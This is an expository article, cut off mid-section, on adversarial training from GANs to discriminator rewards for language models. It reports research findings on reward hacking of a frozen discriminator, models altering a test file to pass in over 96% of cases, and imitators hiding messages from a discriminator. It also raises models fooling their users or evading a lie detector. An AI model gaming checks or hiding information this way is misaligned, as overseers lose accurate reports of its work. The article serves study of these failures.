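# Using adversarial networks to shape and test what models learn

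## How two networks train against each other

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes these numbers in small steps to reduce a measured error. In most training, a person chooses the error measure beforehand and it stays the same. Adversarial training replaces this fixed measure with a second network, which also changes during training. In the basic arrangement, one network, the generator, produces outputs. The other, the discriminator, receives a mixture of genuine and generated examples and estimates the probability that each is genuine. Training uses the discriminator's errors to adjust its own parameters and its probability estimates to adjust the generator's.

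Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced this method, the generative adversarial network (GAN), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. They compared the two networks to counterfeiters and police, each side improving under pressure from the other. A GAN needs only samples, whereas many earlier generative models needed an explicit formula for the probability of an image, and computing with such formulas was often intractable. For some years GANs produced the most realistic artificial images, but diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise step by step, have since overtaken them. In a textbook on generative models, Lu (2026) treats diffusion models as the main method behind current systems. Researchers now also use the adversarial setup to shape how language models answer, to strip information out of a network's internal workings, and to search for inputs on which a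 model fails.

### The game and its solution

The generator G takes random numbers z and turns them into an output G(z). Write p(x) for the probability of an example x in the real data, q(x) for its probability among the generator's outputs, and D(x) for the discriminator's estimate, between 0 and 1, that x is real. The two networks then play for a single quantity V:

min over G, max over D of V = E_data[log D(x)] + E_G[log(1 − D(x))]

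E_data is an average over real examples, E_G is an average over generated ones, and the logarithms are natural. Both terms are negative and rise towards zero as the discriminator's outputs approach 1 for real examples and 0 for generated ones. Training therefore adjusts the discriminator's parameters to raise V and the generator's parameters to lower it.

To solve the game, hold the generator still and find the best discriminator. A single example x contributes p(x) log D(x) + q(x) log(1 − D(x)) to V. The derivative with respect to D(x) is p(x)/D(x) − q(x)/(1 − D(x)), which is zero when

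D*(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

If half of all examples are real, D*(x) is the share of real ones among the occurrences of x. D*/(1 − D*) therefore equals p/q, so a well-trained discriminator contains an estimate of how much too rare or too common each output is. Goodfellow (2017), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, regards this ratio as the key to the method. He notes that the game could also be called cooperative, since the discriminator passes everything it has estimated to the generator.

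The next step is to put D* back into V. Let m = (p + q)/2 be the even mixture of data and output. Then p/(p + q) is half of p/m, and the same holds for q, so each of the two terms yields a constant −log 2 plus a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The KL divergence KL(a‖b) is the average of log(a/b) over samples from a. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Collecting terms gives

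V = −log 4 + 2 · JSD(p, q), where JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is symmetric and measures how much two distributions differ, on a scale from 0 to log 2. Against a perfect discriminator, the generator can lower V only by bringing its output distribution closer to the data. V reaches its minimum of −log 4, or about −1.386, when q equals p, and D* is then ½ for every example.

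### A worked example with two symbols

Suppose the data consist of two symbols, A and B, each with probability 0.5, and the generator produces A too often.

| Symbol | Data p | Generator q | D* = p/(p + q) | log(1 − D*) | log(p/q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.385 | −0.486 | −0.470 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.714 | −1.253 | 0.916 |

The real-data term of V is 0.5 · log 0.385 + 0.5 · log 0.714 = −0.646. The generated-data term is 0.8 · (−0.486) + 0.2 · (−1.253) = −0.639. Their sum is −1.285, compared with −1.386 at equilibrium. Half the difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, 0.051 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms).

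The column log(1 − D*) shows which way the generator moves. Each A it produces contributes −0.486 to its average, and each B contributes −1.253. The generator's updates lower this average, so probability correctly shifts from A to B. If one update brings the output to (0.7, 0.3), the old discriminator is slightly out of date. Refitting it gives D* = 0.417 for A and 0.625 for B, and the divergence drops to 0.021. The push toward B is now weaker, and it disappears when the output reaches (0.5, 0.5).

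Real networks go through the same round, using samples in place of known probabilities. In the 2014 procedure, the computer draws a batch of random numbers and a batch of real examples, and moves the discriminator's parameters one step up the gradient of V (the direction of steepest increase). It then draws fresh random numbers, generates new examples, computes how the discriminator's score for them would change with the generator's parameters, and moves those parameters one step down the gradient. Alternating updates like these, each made against the other network's current version, are called co-training. Goodfellow and colleagues did not train the discriminator to completion between generator steps, partly because of the computation required and partly because the discriminator would overfit on a finite dataset, in the extreme case memorising the real examples.

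They also had to change the generator's objective. Early in training, its outputs are poor and the discriminator easily rejects them. If the discriminator gives a generated image a probability of 0.01, the slope of log(1 − D) with respect to its raw score has a magnitude of only 0.01, so the generator receives almost no signal when it is furthest from its goal. They instead had the generator maximise log D, whose slope at the same point is 0.99. The game keeps the same fixed point, but V is no longer exactly the objective for both networks.

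### Collapse, cycling and the Wasserstein variant

The proof that q ends up equal to p assumes that the discriminator can represent any function, that it reaches its optimum at every step, and that updates act directly on the distribution q. Real training satisfies none of these conditions, and the two-symbol example shows what can go wrong. If the discriminator stays fixed at 0.385 for A and 0.714 for B while the generator trains to completion, the generator learns to output B every time. The refitted discriminator then assigns 0.333 to B and 1 to A, so the generator's best output becomes A every time. The two networks can repeat this cycle for as long as training lasts without the generator ever producing the even mixture.

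Mode collapse occurs when a generator narrows to a few outputs that the discriminator classifies as real. A mode is a cluster of common outputs. Goodfellow traces the problem to the order in which the two networks are optimised. If the generator minimises against a discriminator that has already been optimised against it, the solution is the data distribution. If the order is reversed, the generator maps every input to the single point that the current discriminator rates most real. Alternating gradient steps favour neither order, but in practice they often behave like the second. He reports that total collapse is rare but partial collapse is common. For example, a generator of animal pictures may produce many views of the same dog. He also doubts that the Jensen–Shannon divergence is the cause, since GANs built to minimise other divergences narrow in the same way.

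Cycling can occur even without narrowing. In Goodfellow's example, one player controls a number x and tries to lower the product xy, while the other controls y and tries to raise it. The equilibrium is at x = y = 0. If both players follow their gradients continuously, the point (x, y) circles the equilibrium at a constant distance. If they instead take simultaneous gradient steps of size η, that distance grows by a factor of √(1 + η²) with each step.

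Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, attacked a different weakness, the flatness of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Take real data spread along a vertical line and a generator whose outputs lie on a parallel line at distance θ. For every θ other than zero the two never overlap, a perfect discriminator separates them completely, and the divergence is log 2. Moving the generated line closer does not change that number, so there is no gradient to follow. The Wasserstein distance is the least cost of carrying probability mass from one distribution to the other, cost being mass times distance. Here it equals |θ| and falls steadily as the lines approach. One can compute it as

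W(p, q) = max over f of E_data[f(x)] − E_G[f(x)]

where f ranges over functions whose slope nowhere exceeds 1. A network called a critic plays the part of f. It outputs an unbounded score in place of a probability, because its task is no longer classification. Arjovsky and colleagues kept the slope bounded by clipping every weight of the critic to the range from −0.01 to 0.01, a device they themselves called "clearly terrible", and gave the critic five updates for each update of the generator.

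*Wasserstein GAN* (2017) also argues that one can safely train a critic to its optimum, and that this makes mode collapse impossible because collapse comes from optimising against a fixed discriminator. According to the deep-learning theory text *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), however, limiting the slope does not make the game convex (free of misleading local solutions), remove mode collapse, or guarantee that a neural critic has found the best f. This caution seems right, since the 2017 argument needs an exactly optimal critic and five steps on a clipped network give an approximate one.

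It is still unclear whether adversarial training is inherently unstable. The essay *GANs Didn’t Fail, They Were Abandoned* argues that the instability is largely an effect of small models and small datasets. Its main evidence is BigGAN, a 2018 image generator that became much more stable when its developers moved from about a million training images to some 300 million. It also cites a volunteer project that trained on about 110 million images without diverging, although a software bug kept the image quality low. These are only a handful of runs, without a controlled comparison. They are evidence against inherent instability, but they give little reason to expect stability when small networks are trained together on little data.

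### Why a language model receives a score

An image generator outputs a number for the brightness of each pixel, and a slight change in its parameters changes those numbers slightly. The computer can therefore use the chain rule to work backwards from the discriminator's score to the pixels, and from the pixels to the generator's parameters, to find which small change in each parameter would raise the score. This method does not work directly for text, because a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and then draws one. A slight change in the parameters changes the probabilities smoothly, but the drawn token either stays the same or jumps to another, so there is no slope to show how the parameters should change. Goodfellow named this as an open problem in his tutorial and listed possible ways round it, including an older technique from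 reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions and receives rewards.

That technique has become the usual answer. The discriminator reads the whole text and returns one number, and the number serves as a reward. The language model is now a policy, meaning a model seen as choosing actions, here tokens, and trained by reward. If π(y) is the probability the policy gives to a text y and r(y) is the reward, then

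gradient of E[r(y)] = E[ r(y) · gradient of log π(y) ]

The right-hand side needs no derivative of r. The computer samples some texts, scores them, and raises the probability of each in proportion to its score. It usually subtracts the group's average score first, so that below-average texts lose probability. This signal is less informative than a gradient through pixels, because each score applies to a whole text and doesn't show which word to change.

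Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, set out the full correspondence for a small "student" model that imitates a larger "teacher" from its text alone. The student is both generator and policy, and the discriminator is both judge and reward model. For each prompt, the discriminator sees one answer from each model and learns to score the teacher's higher by minimising −log σ(D(teacher) − D(student)), where D is its score and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, prove that the score that minimises this loss is log(p/q) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Here p is the answer's probability under the teacher, and q is its probability under whatever distribution supplied the student-side answers. This is the same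 ratio as in the original GAN, and the last column of the two-symbol table gives such a reward, −0.470 for A and 0.916 for B.

Because the reward depends on q, it matters whose outputs each side trains on. Training is on-policy when it uses outputs the current version of the model has just produced, and off-policy when the outputs come from elsewhere, such as an earlier version, another model or a fixed collection. Ye and colleagues tested the difference for the discriminator. In one run they froze the student after a warm-up, trained a discriminator on its answers, then froze the discriminator and used it as the student's reward. After about 300 training steps the student was producing answers of up to 1,300 tokens that were far from the teacher's style, yet the frozen discriminator scored them highly. This is reward hacking, in which the policy scores well without doing what the reward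 was meant to measure. When they trained the discriminator alongside the student, they saw no sign of reward hacking over thousands of steps. Ye and colleagues invented the method and screened their saved models for acceptable answer length, so the comparison establishes the danger of a frozen discriminator more firmly than the safety of a co-trained one. *Beyond SFT-to-RL* (2026), which trains models on images and text together, likewise argues that a fixed reward becomes outdated, so it alternates updates to the discriminator and the policy.

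The discriminator can still train on some older answers, however. Ma and colleagues update the student only on fresh answers but fill half of each discriminator batch with comparisons from recent rounds. In their example, the teacher gives two kinds of answer with probabilities (0.8, 0.2) and the student with probabilities (0.2, 0.8). If the discriminator trains only on fresh answers, the rewards for the two kinds differ by log 16, or 2.77. If half of the comparisons come from recent rounds in which the student's answers were evenly split, the gap shrinks to 2.01 and the reward reacts less to any single round. In training, the number of times the discriminator did worse than chance on fresh answers fell from six to one.

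A further safeguard, which Ma and colleagues also apply, is the KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy's output distribution away from that of a frozen reference model. The policy then maximises

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

where β sets how much the departure costs. The best policy is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β). In the two-symbol case, take the generator's starting distribution (0.8, 0.2) as the reference and log(p/q) as a frozen reward. With no penalty the policy collapses to B every time. With β = 1 it lands on (0.5, 0.5), exactly the data. With β = 0.5 it overshoots to (0.2, 0.8), and with β = 2 it stops short at (0.67, 0.33). The exact hit depends on a perfect score. With a learned score nobody knows the right β beforehand, and the penalty only limits how far a mistaken reward can carry the policy.

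Goodfellow called the GAN generator's situation "a strange kind of reinforcement learning", strange because the generator receives the gradient of its reward and because the reward keeps changing. A language model trained adversarially doesn't receive that gradient, but its reward still keeps changing.

### What the adversary acts on

The adversaries described so far judge outputs, as discriminators do. More broadly, an adversary is any network or search procedure that someone trains or runs to make another model fail. Goodfellow's tutorial lists several games outside image generation that have the same mathematical form.

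In some adversarial methods, the adversary searches for a change to an image, or for a prompt, that makes the model's error as large as possible. Training then reduces the error on those inputs. This is still a minimax problem, but the maximum is taken over inputs.

Other adversarial methods use a network's internal states. Between input and output, a network computes long lists of numbers called activations. The activations that encode an input are the network's representation of it, and an adversary can take them as its own input. In domain adaptation, for example, a discriminator predicts from the representation which of two sources an image came from, while the main network trains to perform its task and make those predictions fail. If the representations from both sources have the same distribution, the best discriminator outputs ½ for every image, as at the equilibrium of a GAN. An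 adversary can also change the internal states by adding a small vector to the activations, searching for one that triggers bad behaviour.

A probe also reads internal states, usually for measurement. It is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum of activations passed through a sigmoid. Researchers train it, while keeping the model frozen, to test whether some fact about the input, such as its language or whether it is true, can be read from the representation. If they then train the model against the probe, the probe becomes an adversary, and its failure is harder to interpret.

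The reason is the assumption that the discriminator can represent any function. Suppose the data are pairs of symbols, with AA, AB, BA and BB equally likely, and the generator produces only AA and BB, half the time each. A discriminator that reads only the first symbol finds A and B equally common in the real and generated data. It therefore outputs ½ for every pair, and the game appears to have reached equilibrium. Yet the true divergence is 0.216 nats, four times that of the lopsided generator in the first example. A held-out attacker is a new adversary or probe trained after the model is frozen. It would detect the missing pairs if it compared the two symbols, but not if it also read only the first.

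Researchers who use adversarial methods disagree about how much this gap between the wanted property and the visible one matters. Some use examples and a discriminator to teach behaviour that nobody can write down as a rule. Others use an adversary to remove information that a model should not represent, or generate attacks to train failures out. A related group attacks internal states directly, because a search over inputs may miss failures. Sceptics prefer to keep adversaries out of training and use them to test the finished model. The evidence bears on three disputes: whether a generator learns its task or hides information in its outputs, whether a discriminator learns the intended distinction or an incidental one, and whether training against a lie detector makes a model honest or only harder to catch.

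## The view that a discriminator can teach behaviour no one can specify

Many kinds of good behaviour are easier to show than to define. For example, an experienced programmer usually fixes a bug with a small change. Thousands of such fixes are easy to collect, but a rule that rewards them is much harder to write, because it would have to state how small a change should be, when a larger one is justified, and what makes code readable. If the rule omits something, a model can score well without producing the fixes the rule's author wanted.

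A discriminator can replace a written rule for the reward. It learns to tell the demonstrations from the model's own attempts, and its score becomes the model's reward. If the model's fixes are longer than the demonstrated ones, the discriminator can use length to tell them apart, and the reward favours shorter fixes. Once the lengths match, the discriminator must use another difference. The reward therefore changes as the model's faults change, and nobody has to list those faults beforehand.

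The obvious alternative is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to give a high probability to each step of a demonstration, given the steps before it. In use, however, the model continues from its own earlier steps. One mistake can lead to a situation that no demonstration covers, where further mistakes are more likely. If a model goes wrong once in every 100 steps, it has a 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, chance of completing 50 steps without a mistake. In the other 39% of attempts, it reaches a point its training did not cover. A discriminator scores the model's own attempts, including those that go wrong.

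### Mimicry and meeting halfway

The argument for building safe AI systems this way dates from the early years of GANs. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, wanted to train a system without giving it a goal in the outside world. One option is to train the system to produce whatever its user approves of, but a capable system might learn to fool the user. Another is to train it to imitate the user, but then it needs the user's skills. Christiano expected practical systems to have uneven abilities, so a system might be able to manipulate people before it could imitate them.

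*Mimicry and meeting halfway*, a post by Christiano on Arbital, proposes a game between Hugh, a human, Arthur, an AI system, and Eva, a second AI system that acts as the discriminator. Hugh and Arthur both attempt a task, and Eva guesses who produced which result. Arthur is rewarded for passing as Hugh, as in a GAN. In Christiano's version, Hugh also tries to pass as Arthur, but he must always complete the task. Hugh therefore looks for a way of doing the task that Arthur can copy.

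Suppose Arthur still fails to learn the task. Hugh always succeeds, and Christiano assumes that Eva can tell success from failure, so Eva can tell the two apart. Eva's classifier labels every way of completing the task either "Hugh" or "Arthur", and neither player can find a successful method that gets the other's label. Arthur's failure therefore means that the two have no indistinguishable way of succeeding. Christiano calls the abilities they share their "intersection" and warns that it may be smaller than either player's abilities. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, both can move, but their intersection does not include moving.

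A companion post, Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, applies the idea to a video game. The human expert sometimes collects a star, which the AI system cannot learn to do. The classifier may then learn to label any player who collects a star as human. A system trained against this classifier keeps trying to collect stars and scores few points, even if it could have matched the human's score. In Christiano's scheme, the expert inspects the classifier, stops collecting stars, and lets training continue with a new classifier. The post adds that the classifier must learn to recognise all of Arthur's earlier strategies as well as the latest one, because otherwise the players can cycle through the same strategies, with Eva losing every time.

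Christiano's safety argument is that no part of this scheme optimises for an effect on the world. Arthur's reward depends only on Eva's guess. Hugh is very unlikely to take a catastrophic action, so if Eva can recognise a catastrophe, taking such an action would give Arthur away. The argument depends on Eva having this ability, the game reaching an equilibrium, and Hugh understanding Eva's classifier well enough to adapt to it. Christiano thought the main weakness was that imitating someone is often harder than reaching the same goal by other means. He was less worried that imitation would stop at human level, because the human demonstrator could use AI assistance.

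Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher, gave a more specific reason to prefer a discriminator. Her example in Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* is Sudoku, a number puzzle that is hard to solve and easy to check. Suppose humans always solve the puzzles they receive and the imitator cannot. A discriminator that uses this fact can check each proposed solution and identify the imitator from its errors, even though nobody made solving the puzzle part of the reward.

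Taylor contrasts this with scoring a model by the logarithm of the probability it gives to the human's actual answer. The average score is −(H(p) + KL(p‖q)), where p is the distribution of human answers, q is the model's, and H(p) measures how varied the human answers are. Since nobody knows H(p), an average of −30 could come from a perfect model of very varied answers or a poor model of predictable ones. A discriminator avoids this problem. However, Taylor notes that an imitator could hide messages in its outputs that the discriminator cannot detect. Her argument is strongest when checking an answer is easier than producing it. For other tasks, the discriminator may need to be about as capable as the model it judges.

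### Generative adversarial imitation learning

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) turned the idea into a practical algorithm for simulated robots. The learner receives recordings of an expert policy but no reward from the task, and it cannot ask the expert for more examples. At each moment the simulation is in a state s, such as the positions and speeds of a robot's joints, and the policy chooses an action a, such as the forces to apply.

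The method describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state:

ρ_π(s, a) = π(a|s) · Σ_t γᵗ P(s_t = s | π)

Here π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, P(s_t = s | π) is the probability that the policy is in state s at time t, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later times less weight. Policies correspond one-to-one with the possible sets of these frequencies, so matching the expert's frequencies means matching its behaviour. Behavioural cloning, the robotics name for supervised learning from demonstrations, fits π(a|s) only in states the expert visited, whereas the frequencies also depend on which states the policy's own actions lead to.

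The objective is the GAN objective with state-action pairs in place of images:

min over π, max over D of E_expert[log D(s, a)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π)

D(s, a) is the estimated probability that a pair came from the expert. Ho and Ermon use D for the opposite probability, which does not change the game. H(π) measures the randomness of the policy's actions, and λ sets how strongly the objective favours it. Ho and Ermon set λ to zero on all but one task. When λ is zero and the discriminator is perfect, the policy minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between its frequencies and the expert's.

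Training repeats the following steps:

1. Run the current policy in the simulation and record its states and actions.
2. Move the discriminator one gradient step towards separating these pairs from the expert's.
3. Treat log(1 − D(s, a)) as a cost, and make actions less likely if high costs tend to follow them. A limit on the KL divergence between the old and new policies keeps this step small.

Each action is penalised for what follows it, and states the expert would never reach carry a high penalty. Unlike behavioural cloning, this trains the policy to avoid actions that lead to such states and, if it does reach one, to return to states the expert would visit.

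Ho and Ermon tested the method on nine control tasks, from balancing a pole to making a simulated humanoid run. Each expert demonstration had about 50 state-action pairs. On the harder tasks, the adversarial policy almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, however many demonstrations it had. On the humanoid, it matched the expert with every dataset size they tried, while behavioural cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance. On a simple reaching task, cloning needed fewer demonstrations than the adversarial method.

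Ho and Ermon's algorithm saved on demonstrations, but it needed about as much simulated experience as ordinary reinforcement learning had needed to train the expert from the true reward. They suggested starting from a cloned policy to reduce the amount of experience needed, and several language-model methods now begin with supervised fine-tuning. *Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour Alignment* (2026) says that adversarial losses make imitation depend heavily on the coverage and quality of the demonstrations. Trying to use fewer demonstrations makes that dependence worse.

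### The link to inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from demonstrations and infers a cost function that would explain them. In its maximum-entropy form, it assumes that an expert produces a whole sequence of states and actions τ with probability

p(τ) = exp(−c(τ)) / Z

where c(τ) is the cost of the sequence and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Low-cost sequences are common, and costly ones become exponentially rarer. The difficulty is computing Z, which is a sum over every possible sequence.

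Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, showed that a GAN solves exactly this problem if its discriminator has a particular form. An ordinary discriminator has to estimate p/(p + q) as a whole. If the generator's probability q(τ) can be computed, the discriminator can take it as given and learn only the rest:

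D(τ) = [exp(−c(τ))/Z] / [exp(−c(τ))/Z + q(τ)]

The logarithm of D/(1 − D) is then −c(τ) − log Z − log q(τ). Finn and colleagues let the generator minimise the average of log(1 − D) − log D, which combines the two generator objectives from the original GAN paper. Substituting the formula gives

E_q[c(τ)] + E_q[log q(τ)] + log Z

The generator's objective is the expected cost minus the generator's entropy, plus a term the generator cannot change. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning gives its policy the same objective. The discriminator's best value of Z is an estimate of the required sum from an even mixture of demonstrated and generated sequences. With that value, the discriminator's gradient for c equals the gradient that makes the demonstrations most probable. The adversarial game is therefore a way of recovering the cost function behind the demonstrations.

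A practical advantage of this form is that the optimal cost function depends only on the demonstrations, so it still distinguishes good sequences from bad ones after the generator has learned to match the demonstrations. An ordinary discriminator must change whenever the generator changes, and at equilibrium it outputs ½ for everything. Finn and colleagues thought a cost function independent of the generator might make training considerably more stable. Language models can compute q exactly, so they could be trained with the same discriminator, but Ye and colleagues, for example, use an ordinary scoring network.

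These two papers from 2016 are now mainly of historical interest as algorithms. Their account of why anyone would use a discriminator when q can be computed is still relevant, because supervised fine-tuning is possible in exactly that case. Finn and colleagues' answer concerns a model too limited to reproduce the demonstrations perfectly. Suppose good answers come in two kinds, A and B, while M is a muddled mixture that experts rarely produce. The expert probabilities are 0.49 for A, 0.02 for M and 0.49 for B. The model must choose between a wide distribution and a narrow one:

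| Model | A | M | B | KL(p‖q) | KL(q‖p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.321 | 0.681 |
| Narrow | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 1.242 | 0.594 |

Supervised fine-tuning minimises KL(p‖q), which heavily penalises a model for giving a low probability to something the expert does. It therefore selects the wide model, which produces the muddled answer a third of the time. A policy whose reward is an up-to-date estimate of log(p/q) minimises KL(q‖p), which penalises outputs the expert would rarely produce. It selects the narrow model, which seldom produces M but has almost lost B. In this example the discriminator improves the typical answer but reduces variety. The strength of this preference depends on the method. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) notes that Ho and Ermon's algorithm minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, whereas IQ-Learn,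 a later method, minimises the χ² divergence.

### Copying a teacher that gives only text

Distillation trains a student model on a teacher's outputs. Developers who use a commercial teacher usually see only its answers, not the probabilities behind them, so they usually train the student by supervised fine-tuning on those answers. Ye and colleagues, whose comparison of frozen and co-trained discriminators showed the danger of a fixed reward, also tested whether a student trained adversarially learns more than a supervised one.

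They collected answers from GPT-5-Chat to 200,000 prompts and trained five open student models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. The discriminator started as a copy of the student with an extra layer that outputs a score. Each run took about 2,400 steps, and the supervised baseline had the same training budget. GPT-4o then rated the students' answers against reference answers of its own. The table gives its scores for prompts like those in training and for Dolly, a separate collection of instructions. The teacher, GPT-5-Chat, scored 51.7 on the first set and 49.8 on Dolly.

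| Student | Similar prompts: before | Supervised | Adversarial | Dolly: before | Supervised | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 45.1 | 44.8 | 46.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 47.6 | 47.2 | 48.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 49.1 | 48.2 | 50.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 46.6 | 47.7 | 48.8 |

The adversarial student scored higher in every case. The difference matters most on Dolly, where supervised fine-tuning made all three Qwen models worse. In almost all comparisons, human annotators also preferred the adversarial student more than half the time and rejected it less than 30% of the time. Ye and colleagues found that the supervised student had likely copied the teacher's local phrasing, while the adversarial student had come closer to the overall style of its answers. The supervised 14B student shared more short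 word sequences with the teacher than the adversarial one did, yet it received a lower score.

The 14B student scored slightly above its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, on similar prompts. The test measures how a judge rates chat answers, so this is weak evidence of whether the student matches its teacher in knowledge or reasoning. All the scores are within a few points of each other, and the Llama models gained only about half a point over supervised training on similar prompts.

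A teacher model is not always necessary. *GLARE* (2026) trains a model to predict how meetings will continue. For each meeting, a discriminator learns to rank a positive example above several continuations that the current model wrote, and the discriminator's scores serve as rewards. Nobody has to assign reward values or collect separate judgements about which of two continuations is better.

### Learning to reason from finished answers

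Many demonstrations contain only the result of someone's thinking. An excellent forum answer, for example, may not show how its author arrived at it. Current language models often write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, but supervised fine-tuning on finished answers does not show them what that reasoning should contain. In principle, one could train a model to maximise the probability of the expert's answer, summed over every chain of reasoning that might lead to it, but there are far too many chains to compute this sum.

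*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) avoids the sum by rewarding only the answer. The policy writes its reasoning and then an answer. A critic receives this answer and an expert's answer to the same question, reasons about them, and tries to identify the expert's. The policy earns a reward when the critic chooses wrongly. Reinforcement learning trains a single language model to play both roles.

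In an earlier version the critic judged one answer at a time, and training became unstable as the policy improved. When the two kinds of answer are equally good, the critic can only guess, so the policy's reward is randomly 1 or 0 and its updates follow noise. Cai and colleagues therefore let the critic declare a tie, which gives both roles a fixed partial reward, t. The critic does better to declare a tie whenever t is greater than its chance of being right. For two equally good answers that chance is ½, so setting t above ½ favours a tie and gives the policy a steady reward. A replay buffer, which stores past answers for the critic to keep training on, prevents it from forgetting the policy's earlier strategies.

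The tests covered a puzzle in which four integers must combine to make 24, general mathematics problems, and poetry. The method's accuracy was 13.7% higher than that of the best other methods without an automatic check on the puzzle, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and 8.2% higher on mathematics, using a 7-billion-parameter model. In poetry, its win rate against expert poems, as judged by GPT-5, was 19.1% higher. On the puzzle, the method did nearly as well as reinforcement learning with a program that checks each solution.

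The puzzle result is to be expected from Taylor's argument, since a proposed solution is easy to check. The mathematics result is stronger evidence for the general view, because checking a mathematical answer can require solving the problem again. But seeing both answers makes the critic's task easier. It can declare a tie if the final results agree, and needs to work out which is right only if they differ. The poetry evidence depends on whether GPT-5's preferences are a fair measure of quality.

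### Combining a discriminator with a test of correctness

Some tasks have an automatic check that captures only part of what people want. Unit tests show whether a repaired program works, but they do not show whether another programmer would recognise it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, multiply the result of such a check by the discriminator's score:

R(y) = [1 if y passes the check, otherwise 0] × D(φ(y))

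D is the probability that the output came from the demonstrations. The function φ selects what the discriminator receives. For bug fixes, it removes the model's reasoning and leaves the final program. An output that fails the check gets no reward, however human it looks, and a passing output gets a higher reward if it resembles the demonstrations.

The average reward equals the pass rate multiplied by the average discriminator score among passing outputs. If that score were negative, a higher pass rate would lower the reward, so Damani and colleagues use D itself instead of the log-ratio log(p/q) of earlier methods. In the two-symbol example, with data (0.5, 0.5) and outputs (0.8, 0.2), the generator's average log-ratio is −0.193. Raising its pass rate from 50% to 60% would lower its average reward from −0.096 to −0.116, so training would penalise the improvement. Its average D is 0.451,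 and the same improvement raises the reward from 0.225 to 0.270. D also stays between 0 and 1, which limits the noise in the updates.

Damani and colleagues describe several further devices that keep the two networks in balance:

- For the first 20 steps, only the discriminator trains.
- The discriminator sees only those model outputs that pass the check, since its score has no effect on the others. It therefore cannot succeed merely by recognising wrong answers.
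- Half of the model outputs in each discriminator batch come from a buffer of the most recent passing outputs. The other half come from a random sample of all passing outputs so far, which discourages the two networks from cycling.
- The discriminator stops updating when its accuracy on the latest outputs reaches 80%, so that it does not get too far ahead of the generator.

On bug fixing, accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, about the same as with the unit tests alone. The edits were close to human ones in size, whereas the model trained on unit tests alone tended to rewrite whole programs, although it was prompted not to. In story writing, where the check was another language model's preference, the win rate against human stories rose from 2% to 22%. Training on the preference alone produced a slightly higher win rate, but more than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with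 10% of the human ones.

In the third task, the model had to solve an arithmetic puzzle and return its solution with an unchanged test file, but it could cheat by altering the test. Without a discriminator, the models cheated in more than 96% of cases, even with a KL penalty towards the supervised model. Damani and colleagues explain that the penalty failed because it works token by token, and a cheating answer can reuse most of the usual tokens. With the discriminator, cheating rose briefly around step 30 and then fell to about 1%, while true accuracy increased from 20% to 60%.

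This result is striking because 10% of the demonstrations themselves contained cheating. When 90% of the model's passing outputs cheat, an ideal discriminator scores a cheating output 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9) = 0.1 and an honest one 0.9, which strongly discourages cheating. But once cheating is rarer in the model's outputs than in the demonstrations, the same formula gives cheating outputs the higher score, so an ideal discriminator would not push the rate below 10%. The measured 1% must be partly due to departures from the ideal game. Damani and colleagues do not claim that the method will always prevent cheating.

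Their experiments also show a limit to the general view. When they removed the unit tests and trained on the discriminator's score alone, the model learned to make small edits but did not become better at fixing bugs. The demonstrations plainly show small edits, but correctness is only implicit in them. Cai and colleagues did improve a model's mathematics with an adversarial reward alone, but their critic generates reasoning before its verdict and is given the expert's answer alongside the policy's. No experiment has yet compared the two kinds of judge on the same task.

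The function φ brings back some of the specification that the discriminator was supposed to make unnecessary. For stories, Damani and colleagues had another model summarise each text by plot, style and tone, because a discriminator that read the full stories relied heavily on length and made training unstable. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) goes further and restricts its discriminator to a list of named response properties. People can inspect each property's weight, and the weights adjust as the policy changes. The designers still don't have to choose the weights, but the policy can learn only the listed properties from the reward.

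### One model as both generator and discriminator

A language model can already judge text when a prompt asks it to. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *Self-Generative Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, use this ability to dispense with a separate discriminator. To generate, the model receives four real examples, such as school mathematics problems with solutions, and writes a fifth. The examples change each time, which supplies the variety that random numbers supply in an image GAN. To discriminate, the same model receives one example and answers whether it is real or fake. Its score is

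D(z) = P("Real") / (P("Real") + P("Fake"))

where both probabilities come from the model's next-word distribution.

Because the two roles share their parameters, an update could improve the discriminator by making the generator worse. Wu and colleagues prevent this by treating the generated examples as fixed data when the model learns to discriminate, and the scores as fixed rewards when it learns to generate.

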